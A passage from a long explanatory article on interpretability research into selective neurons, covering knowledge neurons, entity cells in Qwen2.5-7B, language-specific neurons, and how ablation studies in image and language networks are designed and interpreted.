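which is the amount of probability the answer loses if the neuron's activation is zero. They kept the neurons that scored well on most phrasings of a fact and called them its knowledge neurons.

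Each fact had 4.13 knowledge neurons on average, but this number reflects the cutoff rather than a property of BERT, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Some drop was expected, because Dai and colleagues had selected the neurons for nearly the same effect.

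For comparison, the researchers also set the neurons with the highest activations to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5%. These neurons were almost as active on random text as on sentences expressing the fact. High activation is therefore a poor sign that a neuron contributes to an answer, unless researchers also know how active the neuron usually is.

Two facts of the same type, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none. Some of the neurons for "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" may therefore be neurons for capitals in general. About 70% of the answer's probability remains without a fact's knowledge neurons, so most facts probably depend on many more neurons.

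*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls the idea an oversimplification at best. Editing methods that change a model's facts can also change some of its grammar, so their success with facts is weak evidence that the edited neurons specifically store knowledge. Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent relations, such as the one between a car and its maker, and concluded that the structure researchers find depends partly on the method they use. The figure of 4.13 neurons, for example, depends on an adjusted cutoff.

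### The French neuron

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for more than 100 properties of text in seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (learned weights). The properties included the language of a passage and the occupation of a person it names. Their method, sparse probing, trains a classifier on the activations of at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron, so the search finds the neuron that best tracks the property.

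The clearest single neurons each responded to one kind of text, such as French, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron was active on that word only in Go code.

Gurnee and colleagues took neurons that respond to French text in models of different sizes and set their output to zero, one neuron per model. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the error in predicting French text rose by 8%, with little effect on other languages. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the error rose by only 0.2%. A large model may still have a neuron that reliably responds to French, but removing that neuron barely affects how well the model predicts French text.

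Several labels changed on closer inspection. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport were active for almost anything to do with that sport, and the apparent hockey neuron was probably a neuron for Canada. Another neuron picked out the titles of academic papers almost perfectly in the test data, but in ordinary text titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings. The test missed this because its counterexamples were random words, which rarely come from headings.

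They think the French neuron responds to only one thing, but say this is extremely hard to prove. The neuron is also active on French names in passages that aren't in French, so a researcher would have to decide whether those names count as French, then search billions of words for rare exceptions. Some neurons respond to finer distinctions. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes one in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

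### How to find an entity cell

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons closer to the original idea of a grandmother cell. They kept a name fixed and varied what the prompt asked about it, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of a single fact. They used 200 well-known names: 48 people, 82 places, six organisations and 64 other things, mostly films and television series.

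They recorded every MLP neuron in Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first measured each neuron's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* on 399 general prompts. They then standardised its activation *a*:

*z* = (*a* − *μ*) / *σ*

The stability score combines the *z* values from the different prompts about one name:

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

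A tiny constant in both formulas prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell for that name.

The score favours neurons whose activation is both unusual and consistent across prompts. A neuron with *z* values of 10 and 12 on two prompts about Trump has a mean of 11, a standard deviation of 1 and a score of 121. A neuron with values of 2 and 20 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 9, so its score is about 13.

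Yona and colleagues report using only two prompts per name, so a neuron can look steady by coincidence. Values of 3.00 and 3.02 give a score of about 906, far above the score of the neuron with values of 10 and 12. Qwen2.5-7B has more than half a million neurons, so some such coincidences are likely.

The results suggest that most of the candidates aren't coincidences. For 198 of the 200 names, the top neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers (layers 0 to 5). Those layers contain about 21% of the neurons, so we would expect only about 43 of the candidates to be there by chance. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

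The score may favour early layers. At the word "Trump", activations in the first layers depend mainly on the name, which is the same in every prompt. Activations in later layers depend more on the context, such as "origin" or "role", so a neuron there could vary more between prompts even if it represents Trump just as well. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the same score generally picked deeper neurons in four models from other families.

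More importantly, the formula compares a neuron's activation for Trump with its activation on general prompts, but not with its activation for other people. A neuron that was strongly active for every American president could therefore rank first for Trump.

### Suppressing and activating the cells

Yona and colleagues tested each candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and measuring how well the model still recalled facts about the name linked to that neuron. They compared the results with the model's predictions when an unfamiliar name replaced the real one. A candidate passed if the model recalled much less about the linked name, still recalled facts about control names and otherwise worked normally. The automated checks could also include whether the neuron was in an early layer.

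Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 passed, including the Obama neuron from the first section. The pass rate was lower for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82). The candidate for Michael Jackson passed, but those for George Washington, Mark Twain and the actor Amitabh Bachchan did not.

The second test activated a neuron without its name. The researchers took a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with X. They set the model's running state at X to an average over many names, so that it represented something like "some person or thing". Then they changed one neuron's activation to

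*m* + *α* × (*v* − *m*)

where *m* is the neuron's average over names, *v* is its usual activation for Obama and *α* is a scaling factor. If the neuron provides access to what the model knows about Obama, "Michelle" should become a likely answer.

The researchers asked two questions about each of the 131 names, 262 in total. When given the real name, the model had a correct answer among its five most likely next tokens for only 109 questions, so they ran the comparison on those. Activating the correct name's cell recovered 63.3% of these answers, compared with 1.8% for the average state alone and 1.8% for activating a different name's cell.

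The difference is large, and the control with the wrong cell shows that disturbing just any entity cell doesn't produce the answer. A stricter measure required the answer to regain at least 30% of its usual probability and to beat both the wrong cell and no activation by a clear margin. By that measure, 74 of the 131 names passed with one neuron, and using up to five neurons added only one more name.

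The size of the effect is less certain. Yona and colleagues tried nine values of *α*, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each name, which they acknowledge may inflate the result. The comparison is fair only if they also kept the best of the nine values for the wrong cells. A factor of 200 also pushes a neuron far beyond its normal activations, so success at that value shows what the neuron's output vector can do, which may differ from what the neuron does when the model reads "Obama".

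Scoring only the first token of an answer also makes the test easier. The researchers note that a neuron could raise the probability of words associated with a name without the model retrieving the fact.

### Names that share a cell

The same neuron often ranked first when the researchers wrote a name differently. As with the variants of "Barack Obama", "FBI" and its full form led to one neuron, and "Paris" in several scripts led to another. A neuron that responded only to a particular string of letters wouldn't do this. However, these are only three examples, and all are very famous names.

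The published list of cells shows where this breaks down. The 200 names have 197 different cells, because three pairs share one:

| Names | Layer | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Empire of Japan | 1 | 7,726 |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | 2 | 17,460 |
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | 2 | 10,473 |

The first pair might be harmless, since the Empire of Japan is arguably the same country at an earlier time. But Helen of Troy is a person and Troy is a city, and Atlético de Madrid is a football club. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. The simplest explanation is that these neurons respond mainly to "Japan", "Troy" and "Madrid".

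Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, so at least some candidate cells depend on more of the name than its last word.

Neuron 10,473 passed the suppression test for both the city and the football club. Passing the test therefore shows only that a neuron affects an entity more than it affects the chosen controls, not that it affects that entity alone. Michelle Obama or Joe Biden would be a stricter control for Barack Obama than Trump is.

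Other names on the list, such as "Paul", "David", "Georgia" and "Jordan", each belong to many people or places, and the prompt "The origin of Paul" doesn't specify which Paul. A neuron whose activation is steady across such prompts may represent the name, or everything the model associates with it.

### Entity cells in other models

Yona and colleagues repeated the work in six other models. In one, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 names kept the same top neuron, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. This shows that entity cells survive further training, but it isn't an independent replication, because the instruction-trained model started from the original model's weights. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same company, the candidates were again in early layers, but their effects were weaker, and the Obama test was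 too noisy to be a good example.

The results were weaker still in models from other developers:

| Model | Names that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Names that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama and Mistral, only 2.5% of the names passed both tests. A larger share passed in OLMo, but suppressing a neuron there also harmed recall of the control name. In these four models, variant spellings, acronyms and translations of a name led to exactly the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time.

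The difference could come from the models or from the method. Another model might use several neurons for each name, and a search that keeps only the top one would miss the rest. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data may also matter. Whatever the cause, their main result describes Qwen2.5-7B much better than language models in general.

The choice of names also limits the result, because all 200 are popular and the researchers found that the method works better for more popular names. This is expected, since the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have only about 114,000 neurons. If the model has learned more names than that, there can't be a separate neuron for each one. Either the less famous names have no neuron of their own or many names share neurons.

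### Which of the four claims do entity cells support?

The study best supports the claim that the network relies on the unit. Suppressing the neuron damages recall for 131 names in Qwen2.5-7B, and activating it restores many answers. However, the suppression test reversed the neuron's sign instead of just removing the neuron, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The neuron also doesn't have to hold the facts itself. Yona and colleagues think it gives access to facts that later layers store in a distributed way, which is close to what Thomas and French call a bottleneck cell. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have begun to trace whole computations of this sort through sets of neurons.

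The misspellings, acronyms and translations provide some support for the claim that the unit responds to *every* mention of its name. A fuller test would measure recall on ordinary text, including phrases such as "the 44th president" that don't contain the name.

The study doesn't test whether each name has only one neuron. One neuron was usually enough to restore an answer, but others in the same layer might have worked as well.

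To be a grandmother cell in the strict sense, a unit must respond *only* to its own name. Yona and colleagues do not measure this or report how often a cell is active for other names. The 197 different cells are indirect evidence of some selectivity, because a neuron strongly active for all politicians would probably have ranked first for more than one of them. But a neuron can rank first for Obama and still be quite active for a hundred other people.

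Gurnee and colleagues give a reason to expect this. In the early layers of the Pythia models, they found neurons that each seemed to detect a single two-word phrase almost perfectly, but were active for many unrelated phrases in a larger body of text. The entity cells are also in early layers, and a full name is also a phrase of several tokens. But the entity cells were found in different models, so this is only a reason for suspicion. Recording the 197 cells on all 200 names, and then on a few thousand more, would take little work and settle much of the question.

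Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a direct critique of entity cells yet.

### Neurons for languages

Researchers have tested how neurons respond to different languages more carefully than how they respond to different people or places, partly because there are fewer languages. The older method counts how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language and looks for neurons that are active mostly in one. It misses neurons that are below zero in one language and above zero in the others, and neurons that are always active but more strongly in one language.

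*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole range of activations instead. If *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) describe how often a neuron takes the value *v* in two languages, then

overlap = ∫ min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)) d*v*

which is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. For each neuron, the method splits seven languages into the two groups that overlap least. If every overlap between the groups is below a cutoff, about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron counts as a language neuron for the smaller group. This is a fairly lenient standard. At an overlap of 0.40, no single threshold on the neuron can tell the two languages apart with an informedness above 0.60.

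The method selected 3,626 of Llama's roughly 458,000 neurons. Of these, 2,972 belonged to one language and 654 to several:

| Language | Neurons for this language alone | Neurons shared with other languages | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 | 93.3% |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 | 60.0% |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 148 | 42.7% |
| English | 188 | 76 | 28.8% |
| Spanish | 616 | 220 | 26.3% |
| French | 780 | 198 | 20.2% |
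| Indonesian | 915 | 84 | 8.4% |

The overlap is most extreme for Chinese, where 232 of the 403 neurons also belong to Japanese, probably because the two languages share many written characters.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers replaced their activations with their average for the other languages. Replacing the 27 neurons specific to Chinese raised the model's prediction error on Chinese text by 0.01. Replacing the 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the error by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Replacing the 616 neurons specific to Spanish raised the error on Spanish by 1.84.

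Across the seven languages, shifting the single-language neurons raised the error by an average of 1.20 on their own language and 0.006 on the others. Shifting randomly chosen neurons from the same layers by an equivalent amount raised the error by only 0.013. The large effect therefore comes from which neurons the researchers shifted, not how far they shifted them. Accuracy on a reading test also fell by about five percentage points in the target language and stayed the same in the others.

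The older method found only 61 English neurons in Llama, and replacing them did no measurable damage. The new method found 188, of which 120 have a negative average activation on English text. When the researchers tried to steer the model from English into another language, adjusting those 120 neurons produced the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the other 68.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026), a study of English, Chinese and Vietnamese, reached a similar conclusion by choosing neurons for their effect on each language. Masking the neurons for one language harmed performance in that language most and largely spared the others, but the neurons were not exclusive to that language.

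Language models have neurons that favour one language, but these work in groups of hundreds, and no study has found a large model whose French depends on a single neuron. Which languages share neurons also varies between models. English shares neurons most often with French and Spanish in Llama, but with Chinese in Qwen3-4B, which was trained on much more Chinese.

The number of neurons counted as single-language depends on which languages the researchers test, just as a brain cell's apparent selectivity depends on which pictures a patient sees. Without Japanese on the list, the 232 Chinese–Japanese neurons would probably have counted as Chinese-only, and the proportion of Chinese neurons shared with other languages would have been about 36% instead of 93%. Many of the 780 neurons counted as French-only might also respond to Italian or Catalan, which the researchers did not test.

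## What happens when a selective unit is switched off?

Removing one selective unit from an image network hardly changes overall accuracy, but it can make the network much worse at recognising a few classes. In 2018, one group looked mainly at overall performance and concluded that selective units matter no more than others. A second group looked at individual classes and concluded that selective units matter a great deal. Their measurements are compatible, and most of the disagreement is about whether to judge a unit by its effect on overall accuracy or on individual classes.

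### The logic of ablation

A recording can show that a unit is active for pictures of beds, but not whether the network uses the unit. To test this, researchers hold the unit at one value for every input, so that it carries no information about the picture. If the network then makes more mistakes, it was probably using the unit. Researchers normally don't retrain the network before they test it.

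The unit still has to output some number, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because nothing makes it a neutral value for the model. Common alternatives are the unit's mean activation and its activation on a different input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an activation into two parts:

*a*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the average activation and *δ*(*x*) is the part that varies with the input *x*. Replacing the activation with its mean removes only *δ*(*x*), while replacing it with zero removes both parts. Suppose a unit's activation is 12 for butterflies and 10 for everything else. Setting it to zero removes the signal that distinguishes butterflies, but it also removes a constant 10 that was present in the input to later layers during training. This could reduce accuracy on every class.

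Fixing a unit's output at its mean can do significantly more damage than setting it to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This is probably because many units in such networks are inactive for most images, so a constant positive value is a false signal most of the time.

Zero can also do more than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help language models judge whether a statement is true. They pair each statement with one of the opposite kind and define the "dose" of a replacement value *v* as

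*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if it takes its partner's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does.

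The measured effect also depends on how performance is scored. If the probability that a network assigns to the right class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its accuracy stays the same because its answer is still right, but its loss (the error that training minimises, here the negative logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Either score can be averaged over all classes or calculated for one class, and this choice mattered most in the 2018 dispute.

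### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small one for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the loss on test images rose, and compared the rise with the unit's selectivity index.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 in the digit network, far below the value near 1 expected if the most selective units were the most important. Removing many of the highly selective units in that network made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity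 index led to similar results.

Researchers had a further reason to doubt that good networks need selective units. They trained 200 networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs and removed units in random order. The five networks that did best on new photographs withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised random labels were also more fragile than networks trained on correct labels.

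Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may mislead researchers. The first conclusion follows from the correlations if importance means the effect on average loss. The ablations don't establish harm, because a negative correlation shows only that removing more selective units tends to do less damage, not that the network improves without them. The study also measured selectivity only for classes, so a unit that detects wheels could have a low selectivity index because wheels appear in many classes.

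### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and scored every class separately. In one network, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, a unit in the fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

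Each class had 200 test photographs, so overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies:

overall drop = (drop for class 1 + … + drop for class 365) / 365

The youth hostels contribute 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the bedrooms 0.04. Even if the network went from recognising every bedroom to recognising none, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

The overall drop of 0.2 points is about 146 of the 73,000 test photographs. Youth hostels account for 46 of them and bedrooms for 30. The other 363 classes together lost a net 70 or so, about one photograph for every five classes, and a few classes improved slightly.

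The bed unit was not unusual. Removing any one of more than half the units in its layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. Zhou and colleagues also removed several units at once, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect. Some of the gap between chosen and random units was inevitable, since the researchers picked the units whose removal did the most damage.

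A similar objection applies to single units, because removing almost anything will hurt one of the 365 classes more than the rest. Zhou and colleagues checked this with the rotation test from Network Dissection, removing random mixtures of units instead of individual units. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy with the mixtures, so the specialisation is a property of the individual units and doesn't come only from picking out the worst-hit class.

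They also confirmed the earlier finding. In the scene-trained AlexNet, switching off a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. Both groups can therefore be right, because a unit that helps with only a few classes can't change the average accuracy over all 365 classes much, while a less selective unit may help with many classes and so matter more overall.

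Selectivity is still an imperfect guide to which class will lose the most accuracy when a unit is switched off. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each class. It was right for 38% of units in networks it was not trained on, which is far above chance with 365 classes.

### Comparing units within a layer

Part of the negative correlation may also come from mixing layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked the units of small, fully connected networks by their selectivity or mutual information, then removed increasing numbers of them from the top or bottom of the ranking. They preferred this to removing single units because losing one unit has little effect on a network with many similar units.

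When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network trained to classify digits together, removing those with the least information about the class did more damage than removing random ones. This agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found. But most of the low-ranked units were in the first layer, where they detected general features that the second layer needed. When Amjad and colleagues ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative or selective units generally did the most damage.

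Four invented units show how this can happen:

| Unit | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit A | 0.1 | 8 |
| First layer, unit B | 0.2 | 10 |
| Second layer, unit C | 0.7 | 1 |
| Second layer, unit D | 0.8 | 3 |

In each layer, switching off the more selective unit does more damage. Across all four units, however, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

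Amjad and colleagues argue that the paradox resolves the conflict with the earlier study, but it can't explain the whole conflict. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer of their convolutional networks, they found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers and that the later layers showed no relationship. Those networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in their own networks when they used it. The remaining disagreement may therefore come from how the groups trained their networks, or from whether they removed one unit or many.

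### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, asked how few units a class depends on. They removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512, of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a class on the training photographs, then measured the damage on new photographs to avoid choosing and scoring units on the same images.

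For single classes, they used a balanced test that asks whether a photograph belongs to the class, so guessing gives 50%. The results for ski resorts were:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. The pattern was similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

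This is strong evidence that the network recognises a scene mostly with a small fraction of the layer, but not that it has a ski resort cell. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a labelled concept tended to be important for many classes, while units that were important for only one class or none were harder to interpret. The code for a scene is therefore distributed over perhaps 20 units, though some of them are selective for objects.

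The two kinds of test in the table, removing units and keeping only selected units, are not equally reliable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested circuits (sets of connected components) in a transformer, using zeros, means and values from other inputs as replacements. Removing a circuit gave results within seven percentage points of each other across the three replacements. Keeping the circuit and replacing everything else preserved 33% of predictions with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs. Bau and colleagues used zeros, so their figure for keeping only 20 units might be different with another replacement. Their figure for removing those 20 is probably less sensitive to this choice.

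### Removing trees and adding doors

A unit in a classifier activates in response to a picture, and it may or may not affect the answer. An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, so its units activate before the picture exists. A unit that is active where a tree will appear may therefore be helping to produce the tree, but it can't be detecting it.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, tested this by forcing sets of units off and on in generators of indoor and outdoor scenes. They measured the effect of a set as

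average effect = share of pixels showing the object with the units on − share with the units off

In the 2020 study, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church scenes removed 53.3% of tree pixels. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units also produced trees.

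Some objects were harder to remove than others. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that, for the generator, some objects are optional and others are part of what defines the room.

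Forcing units on tests whether they can produce an object, not just whether the generator uses them. Switching on 20 door units in a church scene added a door in suitable locations, such as on a wall or an existing window, and the door matched the building's size and style. The same activations produced nothing in the sky or on a tree, so later layers must combine the door signal with information about its surroundings.

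The group also looked for units that were active where pictures had visible flaws. Switching off 20 of them improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from switching off units in general.

### Ablation in newer models

Recent studies mostly use transformers and usually remove groups of neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated every MLP neuron's effect on the answer and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from a version of the problem with a different answer, and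 tested the model on the other tasks.

Switching off the neurons selected for one domain lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on tasks from that domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. The researchers chose the neurons on one task and measured the damage on another, so the selection method doesn't guarantee this result. Replacing the activations with zeros or means gave similar results. The language neurons were the most specific. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. For the social reasoning neurons, the drops were 7.9% on other social reasoning tasks and 2.0% elsewhere. These are groups of neurons for broad abilities, so they are very different from grandmother cells, but they show that large current models still have specialised parts.

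Switching off selective units also has specific effects in other kinds of transformer. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removed sets of units linked to visual concepts from vision transformers and found that accuracy fell by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random units. In a general-purpose audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz. The model became worse at recognising musical genres, whereas switching off random neurons had little effect.

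*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports an unusually well-controlled test on a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. The researchers took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, and set the neuron or neurons linked to one of those cells to their mean activation. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell barely changed. Both measurements come from the same board in the same run, so general damage to the model can't explain the difference.

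Ahmad and colleagues report that one or two neurons account for more than half of a true-or-false judgement in four language models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron accounts for 52.7% of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements. They measured this by giving the neuron the activation it has for the opposite statement, which reverses its signal. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the change in activation, holding the neuron at a neutral value would remove only about a quarter of the gap, which is still a lot for one neuron out of hundreds of thousands.

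### Why a small effect doesn't show that a unit is idle

Suppose two units each have an activation of 10 for bedrooms, and the network answers "bedroom" if their sum is at least 8. Removing one unit doesn't change the answer, because the other still brings the sum to 10, but removing both makes the network miss every bedroom.

Amjad and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a layer of 500 units in a CIFAR-10 network. They had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify images, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. Redundancy may also explain why the French neuron mattered much less in a large Pythia model than in a small one. Similarly, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2019 experiment in which removing Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit had little effect on the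 network's ability to detect sentiment.

A unit can also be important without being selective. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off units and two classes, where the class is 1 if exactly one of the units is on and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is on for half of the inputs in each class. Its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are therefore zero, but removing it reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

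In language models, other components also seem to compensate for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so might train a model to work with parts missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the effect across many models, but the compensation was incomplete and varied widely.

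Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair happens because some later neurons normally offset part of an earlier neuron's effect and stop doing so when it is removed, not because the network reacts to damage. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for "true" and a second neuron, which responds to the first, subtracts 4. Together they add 6. Removing the first neuron also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, which looks as if other neurons had made up the difference.

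To test this, they varied the dose applied to the main neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later components to the judgement. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = constant + *γ* × *λ*

A component that switched on only after damage would stay flat until the signal fell below some level. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative *γ*, meaning they opposed the main neurons, and 16 reinforced them. The lines also predicted results at intermediate doses that the researchers had not used for fitting. This is good evidence for their account of true-or-false judgements, but they chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

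Researchers can look for hidden backups by removing the main components and then retesting the rest, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does. They can't test every combination, though, because a layer of 512 units has about 131,000 pairs and 22 million triples. A small effect from removing one unit therefore shows only that the network can work without that unit while all the others are intact.

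### What ablation can't answer

Even a large effect shows only how much the finished network depends on the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that the later layers adjusted to the unit's output during training. Removing the unit afterwards therefore doesn't show whether the network had to learn a selective unit to do the task, or whether it would have done better with less selective ones. The AlexNet that lost its bed unit became worse at recognising bedrooms, but a network that never had such a unit might have learned to recognise them just as well from a pattern spread over many units. To find out, researchers have to change how the network is trained.

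## Why do selective units form, and does a network need them?

Researchers have proposed several causes for selective units, but none explains every case. They have made more progress on whether networks need such units. Image networks trained to have less selective units usually lose little accuracy and sometimes become more accurate, although selective units may matter early in training.

### Holding two words in memory

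As the example of grandmother and grandfather showed, distributed patterns can become ambiguous when items appear together. For a network that has to hold two words at once, even the exact sum of their patterns may not identify them. Suppose four units represent four words:

| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| cat | 1 1 0 0 |
| dog | 0 0 1 1 |
| pen | 1 0 1 0 |
| cup | 0 1 0 1 |

Adding the patterns for "cat" and "dog" gives 1 1 1 1, and so does adding those for "pen" and "cup". A later layer that receives 1 1 1 1 can't tell which pair produced it. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. (The superposition hypothesis has a similar name but is a different idea, about how a network could store more concepts than it has neurons.)

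A local code, with one unit per word, avoids this ambiguity.

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) proposed that this is why some brain cells are so selective. They trained recurrent networks with 200 hidden units to read a list of three-letter words and then activate the output units for all of them at once. Their alphabet had 30 letters, ten for each position, so there were 1,000 possible words.

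They scored a hidden unit's selectivity for a letter by taking its lowest activation for any word containing that letter and subtracting its highest activation for any word without it. Any score above zero makes a unit localist, but they required a score above 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. They also counted units that were reliably less active for one letter.

Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, reports their results for a vocabulary of 300 words:

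| Words per list | Recall accuracy | Average number of letter units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

With a vocabulary of only 30 words, the networks developed units for whole words instead. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit.

The number of selective units rose with the number of words the network had to hold, as the theory predicts. But on-off letter units alone can't keep track of which letters belong together. "Bat" and "cop" contain the same six letters as "bop" and "cat", so a network with one such unit per letter would confuse the two pairs. It needs some further signal, such as graded activations or other units. The networks with the longest lists had many letter units and still failed most of the time.

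### Recalling words the network has never seen

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) changed the task so that the network had to reproduce the words one at a time and in order, activating the output units for a word's three letters together. This let them test the network on words outside its training vocabulary. They compared networks trained on lists of up to nine words with networks trained on one word at a time.

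| Training | Vocabulary | Letter units with a gap above 0.5 | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 0 | 81% |
| One word at a time | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Lists | 30 | 0 | very poor |
| Lists | 300 | 14 | nearly as good as for familiar words |

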